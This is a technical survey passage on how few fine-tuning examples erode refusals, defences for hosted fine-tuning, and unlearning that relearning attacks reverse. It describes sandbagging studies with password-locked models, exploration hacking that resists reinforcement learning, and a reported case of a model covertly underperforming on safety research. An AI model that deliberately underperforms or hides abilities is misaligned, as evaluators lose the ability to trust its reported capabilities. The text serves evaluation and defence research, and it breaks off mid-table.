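Any estimate of how few examples it takes to make refusals fail depends on the score that counts as failure, and these scores are noisy. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, a Llama model trained on the same data with the same settings fulfilled 73 or 82 per cent of unsafe requests, depending on the random seed. Some of this variation came from randomness in sampling the replies. One fine-tuned model answered a racist request by rebuking the user in one reply and writing the abuse in another.

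Suppose a model fulfils, on average, 42 per cent of harmful requests after training on 20 examples, 50 per cent after 50 and 58 per cent after 100. If refusal training counts as having failed once the model fulfils 50 per cent of harmful requests, the minimum is 50 examples. But a researcher who trained the model only once could report a minimum of about 30 if the random seed raised every score by 4.5 points, or about 74 if it lowered every score by the same amount.

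Measured harmfulness also depends on the test requests. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmless examples that an earlier study had selected for their effect on safety. The model then scored 1.59 for harmfulness on one set of requests and 2.24 on another. A researcher who used only the first set might conclude that most refusals had survived.

The judge, the person or program that grades the replies, can change the result even more. Some studies count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, while others have a language model grade how harmful each reply is. In one run by Wang and colleagues, 94 per cent of replies contained no refusal phrase, but their average harmfulness was only 2.47 out of 5. Refusals seemed to have almost disappeared, but many of the replies probably gave limited help. Even a judge trained for this purpose makes mistakes.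 The one that Fraser and colleagues used had agreed with human graders at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

These problems matter less for the largest effects, because no plausible choice of seed or judge would turn a rise from 0 to 99.5 per cent into a safe result. They matter much more for claims that a model withstands 50 examples but not 100, or that one defence is a few points better than another. Supporting such claims requires several training runs, more than one set of requests and a fixed judge.

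### Defences for hosted fine-tuning

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers without giving them the weights. The company can then inspect the data, control how the model trains and test the result before releasing it to the customer. Researchers have proposed many defences for this setting, but it is hard to say which is best. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) surveyed 24 recent defences and found that over 60 per cent were tested on a combination of datasets that no other defence used.

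One approach is to screen the training data. Ordinary moderation filters look for harmful text, but harmless-looking examples can also weaken refusals. Hu and colleagues instead estimate what each example would do to the model:

harm score = (training gradient for the example) · (gradient of the safety score)

The safety score is the model's preference for starting its reply to a harmful request with "I", as in "I cannot", over "Sure". Training moves the weights against the training gradient, so an example with a positive harm score would make a refusal less likely. If the fine-tuned model fails a safety test, the service removes the examples with the highest harm scores and trains again from the original model.

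The table compares this method, GradShield, with other defences on Llama-3.1-8B by the percentage of attacks that succeeded after fine-tuning. The second column of results comes from examples that weaken refusals without being openly harmful, and gives the mean and standard deviation over five seeds.

| Defence | Openly harmful examples | Indirectly harmful examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98 | 75 ± 12 |
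| OpenAI's moderation filter | 75 | 29 ± 14 |
| Llama Guard, another content filter | 7 | 53 ± 25 |
| Adding safety examples to the data | 93 | 8 ± 4 |
| Adjusting the adapter after training | 99 | 62 ± 29 |
| GradShield | 1 | 1 ± 1 |

GradShield also preserved performance on the customer's task, which was summarising conversations. It was less effective when 90 per cent of the data was harmful, and attacks still succeeded 25 per cent of the time after two rounds of filtering, but a service could reject a dataset like that. The larger weakness is that the method uses the safety test to decide whether to filter and when to stop, so it can't protect against failures the test misses.

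A second approach limits how far training can move the model. The 2024 study by Qi and colleagues multiplies the usual gradient for each token by a weight:

w = 2 / (1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

p_old is the probability the original model gave the token, p_new is its current probability, and β sets the strength of the limit. At the start of training the two probabilities are equal, so w is 1. If training raises a token's probability from 1 to 10 per cent, w falls to about 0.02 when β is 2, but only to 0.89 when β is 0.1. The researchers used the stronger limit for the second to fifth tokens, an intermediate one for the first, and the weaker one for the rest.

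Protecting particular tokens during fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat from 88.9 to 4.6 per cent when the training examples were harmful. With a harmless summarisation dataset, the rate fell from 23.4 to 3.2 per cent and the quality of the summaries barely changed. On school mathematics, accuracy after fine-tuning was 37.4 per cent with this protection and 41.7 per cent without it. Other methods protect parts of the network instead. Li and Kim froze 7.5 per cent of the units and report that the model kept its refusals while learning new tasks. *RefusalGuard* (2026) limits how much fine-tuning can change the internal patterns that produce refusals.

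A provider can also restore refusals after training. Guo and colleagues did so with ten examples, and general test scores mostly held up, but the damage they repaired came from harmless data. The adapter adjustment in the table above, also applied after training, had no effect when the training examples were openly harmful.

Some evidence suggests that commercial safeguards help. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service on the same harmless datasets, the model became less harmful than before, and the service's log recorded a safety evaluation. They could not see what OpenAI had done, so they couldn't tell which measure was responsible.

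All three approaches depend on the provider controlling the training. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it without the screening, limits or repairs. Protecting published weights requires safeguards inside the model that withstand further training, which is much harder.

### Willingness and competence

Whether a model can help with a dangerous task depends on both its willingness to answer and its competence:

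share of questions answered correctly = share answered × share of those answers that are correct

Suppose two models refuse all 50 questions about the Orrin 7 lock from the first section. One learned the lock's service manual in pretraining, and the other has never seen it. After ten examples that teach them to stop refusing, both answer every question. The first gets 40 right using what it learned from the manual, while the second invents a mechanism each time and gets none right.

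Removing refusals does not give a model knowledge it lacks, and it may reduce the model's competence. The Llama model that lost most of its refusals after 100 harmless examples also lost nearly 14 points on MMLU. A safety benchmark that counts every attempt to comply as harmful can hide this loss. Fraser and colleagues found that their judge had marked some essentially harmless replies as fulfilling a request for insults.

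The small example counts in this section therefore measure how easily training changes a model's willingness to answer. They can't show how much data it would take to teach a model something it never learned, or to restore knowledge that a developer tried to remove through unlearning. To find out whether a model that refuses has dangerous knowledge, an evaluator has to get past the refusals and check whether the answers are correct.

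## Recovering abilities a model has been trained to hide

A model that answers every question on a test may still get some wrong on purpose. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because evaluators have to measure it against the model's real ability, which they may not know. If fine-tuning raises a score from 20 to 50 per cent, the model may have been hiding exactly those 30 points, it may still be hiding more, or it may have learned something new.

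Researchers train test models to hide a skill whose level they know. They can then compare a model's score after an elicitation attempt with its score when it isn't hiding the skill.

### How a password lock works

The standard test model is a *password-locked model*, which performs well when the prompt contains a password and imitates a weaker model when it doesn't. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced these models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. Their procedure has five steps:

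1. Train a small, weak model to attempt a task, and collect its answers, many of them wrong.
2. Collect good answers, usually from a strong model trained to do the task well.
3. Fine-tune the strong model on both sets. The prompts paired with good answers contain the password, and the prompts paired with poor answers don't.
4. Check that this locked model scores well with the password and badly without it.
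5. Fine-tune it again without using the password, and see how much of the difference comes back on new problems.

The default password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80 per cent of the poor-answer examples, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish is quite stabby," so the model had to learn the right sentence rather than react to any odd addition. On mathematics problems, up to ten worked examples in the prompt did not unlock the model, nor did paraphrases of the password or two simple jailbreaks.

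### How few demonstrations are enough

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide their abilities on four main tasks, then fine-tuned them on correct answers, mostly written by GPT-4 or taken from the dataset.

| Task | Locked model | Weaker model it imitates | Demonstrations needed to recover most of the skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code | DeepSeek Coder, 7 billion parameters | Pythia, 1 billion | Often one |
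| Competition mathematics | DeepSeek Math, 7 billion | Pythia, 1 billion | Often one |
| Explaining a mistake in code | DeepSeek Coder, 7 billion | Pythia, 1 billion | A few, but the score levelled off well short of the full level |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral, 7 billion | Pythia, 7 billion | A few hundred |

The multiple-choice task probably needed more examples because each answer is a single letter. With four options, a letter carries at most 2 bits of information, while a page of code carries far more and is harder to memorise. The counts cover only unique examples. The researchers trained the model on each one many times, so even one demonstration meant many updates.

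The score on the third task fell short because of the demonstrations. The locked model had learned its good explanations from a version trained with reinforcement learning, whose explanations were better than the reference ones. When the researchers used that version's answers as demonstrations instead, the score came close to the full level.

### Whether unlocking one skill unlocks others

Demonstrations from one area usually unlocked the others. Training on 512 algebra problems, for example, restored mathematical ability in general, and when a model had locks on both code and mathematics, demonstrations of one improved performance on the other. This worked even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were lower quality to begin with. Transfer between the subjects in MMLU was less consistent.

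Transfer between tasks fails when a model hides only one ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained two versions of Llama-3.3-70B to underperform. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on cybersecurity challenges that involved tools. A single demonstration of almost any task raised Cedar's scores on the rest, but demonstrations of other tasks did almost nothing for Oak's cybersecurity score.

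This is probably because Oak was already performing as well as it could on the other tasks, so demonstrations of them had no underperformance to correct. Greenblatt and colleagues, by contrast, had locked every subject they tested. An evaluator who can only train a model on safe tasks therefore can't count on exposing a dangerous skill if the model hides that skill but not the safe ones.

### A harder lock

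Hofstätter and colleagues made a more resistant test model by applying *circuit-breaking*, which developers also use as a safeguard, to a password-locked model. Circuit-breaking trains the model so that its internal activations, as well as its answers, are different when the password is missing.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both the ordinary and the circuit-broken models, but activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's activations, did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever an evaluator can do it, and their results suggest that combining methods helps.

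The failure of steering seems to have come from the way they applied it. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, replace part of the activation instead of adding to it:

new activation = h − (h · v)v + t × v

Here h is the original activation, v is a direction of length 1 that separates honest answers from sandbagged ones, and t is the model's position along v when it answers honestly. In one small Qwen model, the position along v was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61 per cent of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero recovered only about a third of the accuracy gap on average, while setting it to the honest value recovered 98 per cent. Across eleven password-locked models, this method recovered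 94 to 101 per cent, about the same as fine-tuning.

In two of these models, two pairs of honest and sandbagged examples were enough to find the direction. However, the researchers got the honest examples by supplying the password, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. When they obtained the reference entirely without the password, the method recovered only about 28 per cent. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how simple the lock is inside the network than of how an outsider could open it.

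Le and colleagues also built their own circuit-broken model, and none of the methods they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19 per cent of its hidden ability. The model still had the ability, because it scored within four points of its normal level when given the password. Removing the part that circuit-breaking had added turned it back into an ordinary locked model.

On a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues released, the new method appeared to recover 89 per cent when the researchers looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. But much of the model's text was incoherent, and the figure fell to 35 per cent when they counted only coherent answers. An evaluator who scores only answer letters could badly overestimate how much usable ability has returned.

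### Different results from the same number of demonstrations

Most counts of the demonstrations needed to recover an ability are averages, which can hide runs that failed completely. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) repeated each experiment five times with 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations. The models in this comparison had not been trained to hide their abilities and underperformed only when the prompt told them to.

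The researchers compared full fine-tuning with a targeted method. For the targeted method, they looked for groups of attention heads (the units that make up attention layers) that normally act together, found the heads whose links to their group weakened most during sandbagging, and trained a small number of parameters only at those heads. The table gives MMLU accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs.

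| Demonstrations | Mistral 24B, full fine-tuning | Mistral 24B, targeted | Qwen3 32B, full fine-tuning | Qwen3 32B, targeted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.3 | 24.3 | 27.3 | 27.3 |
| 4 | 68.1 ± 9.4 | 71.4 ± 2.8 | 63.6 ± 19.3 | 70.3 ± 1.3 |
| 8 | 69.9 ± 1.8 | 72.2 ± 0.7 | 66.0 ± 13.1 | 69.8 ± 2.7 |
| 16 | 67.9 ± 3.3 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 73.8 ± 2.0 | 71.5 ± 0.8 |

Under full fine-tuning, going from 4 to 16 demonstrations raised Qwen's average by about ten points and cut the spread across runs to about a tenth of its earlier size. On ARC, a school science test, Qwen averaged 77 per cent after four demonstrations, with a standard deviation of 32. Those figures would fit four runs at about 91 per cent and one at about 19, close to the 17.8 the model scored before training. An evaluator who trained the model only once and got the bad run would have concluded that it knew almost no science.

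The study used more data than the four demonstrations. The researchers chose the settings for every method using 400 held-out questions, and they needed hundreds of questions to find the right heads.

The same methods gave very different results on password-locked Mistral models from Hofstätter and colleagues. Full fine-tuning reached an average of only 28 per cent on one model and 18 per cent on the other, while five worked examples in the prompt gave 58 and 51 per cent. Greenblatt and colleagues found the reverse for mathematics, where examples in the prompt did nothing and a little fine-tuning was enough. One group locked its models by training them to give wrong answers, and the other by training them to imitate a weaker model. The tasks also differed, so it isn't clear which difference matters more, but the number of demonstrations needed to undo one kind of lock is a poor guide to the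 number needed for another.

### Removing underperformance without being able to detect it

Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* points out that sandbagging differs from many other risks of misaligned AI because the model does badly at a task on purpose. Training the model to do the task well therefore directly counteracts sandbagging, and an evaluator may be able to remove the behaviour without proving that it was there.

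Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested this in a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, of which only Cedar and Oak were sandbagging. It gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the other team, which had to identify the sandbaggers. When the second team could only read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, it classified only one of the five models correctly. It was over 90 per cent confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and recommended Cedar for release.

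When the rules allowed training, the team fine-tuned models on a single correct solution to a task. This exposed Cedar, and the researchers found after the contest that it would have exposed Oak too if the team had had time. But the final count was still only two out of five, partly because honest models also improved. One gained ten points on a set of hard science questions, and most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses, where the opponent always played the same way, so a model could repeat the demonstrated game.

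The size of a gain from training is also a poor measure of how much ability a model was hiding. Oak's cybersecurity score rose by about 35 points after training on one demonstration, but the password raised it by only 13. Some of the difference probably came from ordinary improvement at the task, and some may have come from the procedure, since the researchers trained for many passes and kept the version that scored highest on the evaluation. Taylor and colleagues recommend routinely training models on the task being tested, even when no one suspects sandbagging.

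Simpler forms of detection have mixed results. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports a test that asked models directly whether they had sandbagged. An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B wrongly answered yes to 3 of 11 such questions and a smaller Llama to 6, while three other ordinary models made no such mistakes. Adding random noise to a model's weights sometimes disrupts the hiding more than the skill, so the score rises. Taylor and colleagues found this method too unreliable to separate sandbagging from ordinary underperformance. It recovered at most 3 per cent of the gap in the eleven locked models that Le and colleagues tested.

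### When nobody can write a good demonstration

Fine-tuning on correct answers requires someone to supply them, which may be impossible if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of its evaluators. Greenblatt and colleagues simulated this situation by fine-tuning locked models on demonstrations from Llama 7B, which performed worse on the tasks than the locked models could. The locked models then outperformed Llama 7B but often remained well below their full scores, even with more demonstrations.

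If evaluators can at least recognise a good answer, they can use reinforcement learning. In each round of a version called *expert iteration*, the locked model answered 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on 64 of its answers, choosing correct ones first. They ran 50 rounds, for 32,000 answers in all. This recovered most of the locked model's hidden skill at writing code and explaining mistakes, provided that the weak model it imitated was sometimes right.

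Reinforcement learning only works if the model sometimes succeeds. It therefore did worse on mathematics, where the locked model had been trained to imitate a very weak one, and it failed on models trained to produce random text. Fine-tuning first on 16 answers from a model of moderate ability helped a lot, apparently because it gave the locked model a better starting point.

A model could also avoid good answers so that training has nothing to reinforce. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B models to underperform on biology and coding tests. Some of these models kept their low scores throughout reinforcement learning that improved ordinary models, and an evaluator watching only the scores would have concluded that they couldn't learn the task. Others, which had been trained less strongly to underperform, recovered.

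Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers quickly restored the same models' abilities. On the coding test, the answers came from a model with less than a third as many parameters, and the researchers kept only the good ones. This suggests that demonstrations from a weaker model can be enough if someone can filter them. The Llama 7B experiment did not filter its demonstrations. Filtering doesn't help on problems that the weaker model never solves, and those are the problems that matter most when the hidden ability exceeds anything the evaluators have.

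### How closely artificial locks resemble real concealment

A password lock is a simple rule that researchers train into a model, usually at the end of training. Concealment that arose during training might depend on the context in more complicated ways, or the model might reason about when to hide an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues add that their locked models had practised the hidden skill during the locking, which may have made it unusually easy to recover.

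To test whether the locks were easy to remove because they were added late in training, researchers trained very small, 18-million-parameter models to apply chains of simple functions to numbers. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that acquired it through later fine-tuning. The number of demonstrations was still small, but a toy task can't show how the ratio would change in a large model.

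Other attempts to build sandbagging models also suggest that the locks are fragile. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports difficulty training models whose sandbagging survived even weak countermeasures. This could mean researchers are bad at building realistic test models, or that lasting concealment is hard to produce at all.

Le and colleagues tested a more natural case by rewarding a model for wrong answers whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation, using varied wording and no password. Their activation method recovered 99 per cent of the gap. When they rewarded a model for underperforming in longer written answers, the method failed in three of four runs because the signal was not concentrated at any single point in the answer.

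Some evidence suggests that models also hide abilities without being trained to underperform. Jang and colleagues found that leading models sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about their training. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that an OpenAI model covertly underperformed. Such cases would test elicitation better than any artificially locked model, but these models have no password that would reveal how well they could have done.

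### What a failed attempt shows

A failed elicitation attempt shows that one procedure, with its particular data and settings, did not raise the score. The model can still have the skill, as the circuit-broken model did when every method Le and colleagues tried failed to recover it. A failure is stronger evidence of real inability if the demonstrations came from the task itself, several runs give the same result, and the same procedure works on a test model with a known hidden skill.

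How much stronger depends on how often the procedure works. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is hiding a skill. If the procedure exposes 95 per cent of hidden skills, and never raises the score of a model that isn't hiding one, a failure lowers that chance to about 1 per cent:

(0.20 × 0.05) ÷ (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80) ≈ 0.012

If the procedure exposes half of hidden skills, the chance falls only to 11 per cent. Evaluators can estimate the procedure's success rate only on models they trained to hide skills themselves, so they may greatly overestimate it for a model that learned to hide a skill in some other way.

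## How quickly unlearned knowledge returns, and what an unlearning claim must show

Developers sometimes want a trained model to lose knowledge that is dangerous, private or copyrighted. The most reliable method is to delete the material from the corpus and repeat pretraining, but this is usually too expensive. *Unlearning* is a cheaper substitute in which developers train the finished model further on a *forget set*, the material they want to remove, and use a *retain set* to preserve everything else.

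After unlearning, a model does badly on questions about the forget set. This doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, since a model that refuses to answer or is locked with a password also does badly. Researchers therefore use *relearning tests*, in which they fine-tune the unlearned model and see how quickly the knowledge returns. It has returned after training on 50 documents, and in some cases after training on text about other topics.

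### How the main methods work

*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training, so each update lowers the probability the model gives to forget-set text. The loss has no minimum, so the training has no natural stopping point and can wreck the model. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, and accuracy on general questions fell from 65.7 to 26.8 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

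*Preference-style losses* weaken the push as the model forgets. The best known is negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats forget-set text like a response that people rejected. In effect, it multiplies the gradient-ascent update by a weight:

w = 2 / (1 + (p_old / p_new)^β)

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the original and current models give to the whole text. The weight starts at 1. With β at 0.1, the value Ataee and Triantafillou used, it falls to about 0.02 once the text has become 10^20 times less probable. A text of 200 tokens reaches that point when each token has become only about a fifth less probable.

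*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) changes the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. Its loss has two parts:

loss = average of ‖h_f − c × u‖² + α × average of ‖h_r − h_r,old‖²

- h_f is the activation at a chosen layer when the model reads forget-set text.
- u is a random direction that stays the same throughout training, and c sets how far to push along it.
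- h_r and h_r,old are the current and original activations on retain-set text.
- α sets how strongly to protect the retained material.

The first part of the loss moves the activations for all forget-set text towards one meaningless point, and the second keeps the other activations where they were. Neither part requires the stored facts themselves to change. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, suggest that moving the activations adds noise to the network that obscures the knowledge. The direction of the move has little effect on how far scores on hazardous questions fall. In a close variant of RMU, a random direction lowered Zephyr-7B's score on these questions from 54.4 to 25.6 per cent. A direction associated with truthful answers lowered it to 28.2 per cent, and also raised the model's accuracy on a truthfulness test from 39.0 to 44.9 per cent.

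*Circuit-breaking*, which also served to build a harder password lock in the previous section, has no target point. It penalises similarity between the new and old activations until they are at right angles. A related method, *MLP breaking*, does this to the outputs of the feed-forward layers, where models appear to store many facts:

loss = max(0, (h · h_old) / ‖h_old‖²)

If an activation keeps 30 per cent of its original length along the old direction, the loss is 0.3. When the activation is at right angles to the old direction, the loss is zero and stops changing the activation.

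### Measuring hazardous knowledge with WMDP

The usual test for unlearning dangerous knowledge is WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It includes 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. The questions cover background knowledge related to weapons and attacks without giving instructions for either, so a model's score is only indirect evidence of whether it could help someone build a weapon.

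RMU can greatly lower WMDP scores while also damaging ordinary knowledge of neighbouring subjects, and a general accuracy average can hide that damage. In Ataee and Triantafillou's experiments, RMU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's WMDP score from 69.8 to 32.9 per cent in biology and from 44.2 to 25.9 per cent in cybersecurity, while general accuracy fell by only one point. Accuracy on ordinary questions in neighbouring subjects fell much more, from 77.5 to 60.0 per cent in biology and from 75.0 to 50.0 per cent in computer security. These sets of ordinary questions are small, so the exact sizes of those falls are uncertain.

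### Testing facts that the retraining leaves out

A simple relearning test has an obvious flaw. If researchers fine-tune a model on the removed facts and it then answers questions about them, it may have learned them again from the new data. Deeb and Roger addressed this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). Their test splits the facts in the same way as the test for telling teaching from elicitation, but starts from an unlearned model:

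1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the dates of unrelated events.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Divide them at random into a training part and a held-out part.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on the training part only.
5. Test it on the held-out part.

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn 100 unrelated facts about the Orrin 7 lock, then fine-tunes it on 80 of them. On the other 20, the model gets 18 right before unlearning, 5 after unlearning and 16 after fine-tuning. Those 20 facts can't be inferred from the 80, so the recovered answers must come from information still in the weights. If that information were gone, the model would still get only about 5 right after fine-tuning.

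The argument holds only if the facts are independent and the fine-tuning doesn't teach a general trick for the test. On WMDP-Bio, for example, always choosing the longest answer could account for a rise from 25 to 40 per cent. Giving a retrained control the same fine-tuning would show how much of the rise to discount.

Deeb and Roger reported that fine-tuning recovered 88 per cent of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. The result covers the methods of 2024, and the percentage is a share of the original accuracy, not of the accuracy lost. If unlearning cut a model's accuracy from 60 to 28 per cent, recovering 88 per cent of the original would bring it back to 52.8 per cent, and the model would regain about 78 per cent of what it lost.

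Xiao, Xu and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). On cybersecurity questions, the model regained about 98 per cent of the lost accuracy after unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO, and 90 per cent after RMU. On biology questions, it regained 62 per cent after RMU. After gradient ascent, its biology score rose to 69.0 per cent, above the original 64.0, so some of the rise must have come from something other than recovered knowledge.

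### What 50 documents can restore

Ataee and Triantafillou measured recovery by fine-tuning each unlearned model on 50 documents from the forget set, with five passes and batches of four. If each document was one training example, that makes about 65 updates, far below the study's cap of 500. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B in per cent. Before unlearning, the model scored 65.7 on general questions, 69.8 on biology and 44.2 on cybersecurity.

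| Unlearning method | General score after unlearning | Biology: unlearned → relearned | Cybersecurity: unlearned → relearned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 64.7 | 32.9 → 69.4 | 25.9 → 44.1 |
| Adaptive RMU, a variant | 61.4 | 26.9 → 68.7 | 25.6 → 44.2 |
| NPO | 62.9 | 52.9 → 69.4 | 27.6 → 42.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.8 | 24.7 → 24.7 | 26.6 → 26.6 |
| RSV, another activation method | 65.7 | 70.5 → 70.5 | 44.1 → 43.7 |

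Nearly all the knowledge that RMU had apparently removed came back. Fifty documents of the lengths the study used for unlearning contain at most 38,400 tokens, so five passes over them total at most 192,000. That is about 1/1,600 of the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest runs on models with filtered pretraining data.

The last two rows show no recovery, but neither method worked. Gradient ascent had destroyed the model's general ability, and RSV had not removed anything. A table that listed only the size of the recovery would rank these two methods best. Even a collapse may be reversible. Gradient ascent also reduced Zephyr-7B to guessing, but the same fine-tuning recovered an average of 16.5 points on the hazardous questions.

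After RMU, fine-tuning also returned the neighbouring subjects to their exact scores before unlearning, 77.5 per cent for ordinary biology and 75.0 for computer security. This suggests that RMU had suppressed a broad area of knowledge and that a little fine-tuning lifted the suppression from all of it at once. Recovery may have been unusually easy in this test because the fine-tuning trained adapters on the same layers that the unlearning had changed.

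### Recovery from text that contains none of the answers

Unlearned knowledge can also return when the model is fine-tuned on other topics. In one example from Deeb and Roger's test, a model that had unlearned business questions from MMLU could answer them again after fine-tuning on other subjects, such as chemistry (cited in Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Benign Relearning*).

Yoon and colleagues argue that the form of the fine-tuning sentences often matters more than their subject. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and had a model unlearn everything about ten of them. They then tested whether fine-tuning would let the model again give an author's full name when asked who was born in a certain city on a certain date. They compared fine-tuning on other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born or what they did,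 with fine-tuning on questions that used the test's wording to request the full names of different authors.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the unlearned authors did not bring their names back, even with many updates. Training on name questions about other authors restored them after a few updates. This is striking because the first set of questions often contained the missing names and the second did not. A model can't work out one invented name from another, so the names must still have been in the weights. The unlearning had apparently suppressed a kind of answer more than the facts themselves.

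In another experiment, models unlearned trivia about Harry Potter. Fine-tuning them on "Lorem ipsum" filler text then restored about as much of it as fine-tuning them on passages about Harry Potter. Yoon and colleagues propose rewriting the forget set in many sentence forms before unlearning. They report that this reduced recovery and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

Fine-tuning on material that the developer meant to preserve can also bring back unlearned knowledge. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, measured *extraction strength*, the share of a memorised answer that a model can complete exactly when given the rest as an opening. After RMU, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.105 on the removed TOFU answers. Fine-tuning it only on the retain set raised this to 0.412. A customer who fine-tunes an unlearned model on harmless data could therefore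 undo the unlearning by accident, much as fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

### Why so little training is enough

Xiao and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They recorded a model's activations on the forget set and found that a few directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along those directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change. Changes along the minor directions were more likely to survive relearning.

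Their approximate formula for the share of a change that relearning reverses is

share reversed = 1 − exp(−k × σ² × T)

where σ² is the variance along a direction, T is the number of relearning steps and k is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. If ten steps reverse 90 per cent of the change along the first, they reverse only 2.3 per cent along the second, which would take 1,000 steps to reach 90 per cent.

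The formula assumes that the network responds linearly to small weight changes, so it is only approximate. But it fits how knowledge returns in the TOFU experiments. The major directions carry what many texts share, including topic and sentence structure, so training on one text can restore these directions for others.

### Attempts to make unlearning last

One approach is to train against simulated tampering. In each round, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, then adjusts the real model so that the attacked copy still does badly. Tamirisa and colleagues developed a well-known version in 2024, and O'Brien and colleagues list its tests as lasting up to 500 steps. Simulating an attack in every round takes a lot of compute, and the training may not protect against attacks that differ from the simulated ones.

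Another idea is to distil the unlearned model into a new one, which starts from random weights and learns to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Any knowledge that is still stored but no longer appears in those outputs should not be passed on. But the new model has to learn everything else again, which can take a large share of the computing used in pretraining.

Starting with fresh weights probably matters. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a model that had memorised a text to imitate one that hadn't. The trained model stopped reciting the text and kept nearly all its other abilities, but a simple classifier reading its activations could still tell memorised text from a similar control with 92.2 per cent accuracy. After five ordinary unlearning methods, the classifier was right every time.

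#### Gradient sealing

In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to block the updates that an attacker would need. Many models pass signals through units called gates, and the gradient a gate passes back during training depends on the slope of its response to its input. For the function that Llama and Qwen models use, the slope is 0.5 at an input of 0, and its magnitude falls to about 0.03 at −5 and 0.0004 at −10. A gate with a strongly negative input therefore passes back almost no gradient.

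The researchers first fine-tune a copy of the model on examples of the forbidden subject and record which gates' inputs rise most. They then train the original model to keep those inputs strongly negative, while suppressing forbidden answers and preserving performance on the retain set.

The test used Zephyr-7B and ran 150 updates in batches of 16 on documents that the unlearning had not included. After 125 updates, the sealed model scored 34.1 per cent on hazardous biology and 30.2 on cybersecurity, compared with 65.4 and 43.8 for an undefended model. The released model had to keep at least 95 per cent of its general usefulness.

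The advantage over older methods was small. Under the same attack, a model unlearned with RMU scored 34.8 per cent on biology and 32.5 per cent on cybersecurity. All nine methods in the comparison stayed at or below 40 per cent on biology, including some whose effects other studies have reversed almost completely, so the attack was probably too weak to distinguish lasting defences from fragile ones.

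Li and colleagues also tested whether sealing could stop a model from learning private facts it had never seen. It did little to protect the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, when the attacker's examples differed from the defender's. After five passes, extraction strength was 93 per cent with sealing and 91 per cent without it. Sealing lowered it to 45 per cent when attacker and defender used identical data, but a real developer won't have the attacker's data in advance. The seal is also far from complete, since the average slope of the selected gates fell by only about 24 per cent in a smaller Qwen model.

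#### Minor-component unlearning

Xiao and colleagues use their analysis of activations to make unlearning's changes where relearning reverses them most slowly. Their method, *minor-component unlearning* (MCU), removes the major directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. It works best with CIR, an earlier technique that filters similar directions out of the weight updates. The table also includes SAM, which trains a model so that small changes to its weights are less likely to undo the forgetting. Scores are in per cent on held-out facts in Deeb and Roger's test on Llama-3.1-8B.

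| Method | MMLU after unlearning cybersecurity | Cybersecurity: unlearned → relearned | Biology: unlearned → relearned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | 64.0 |
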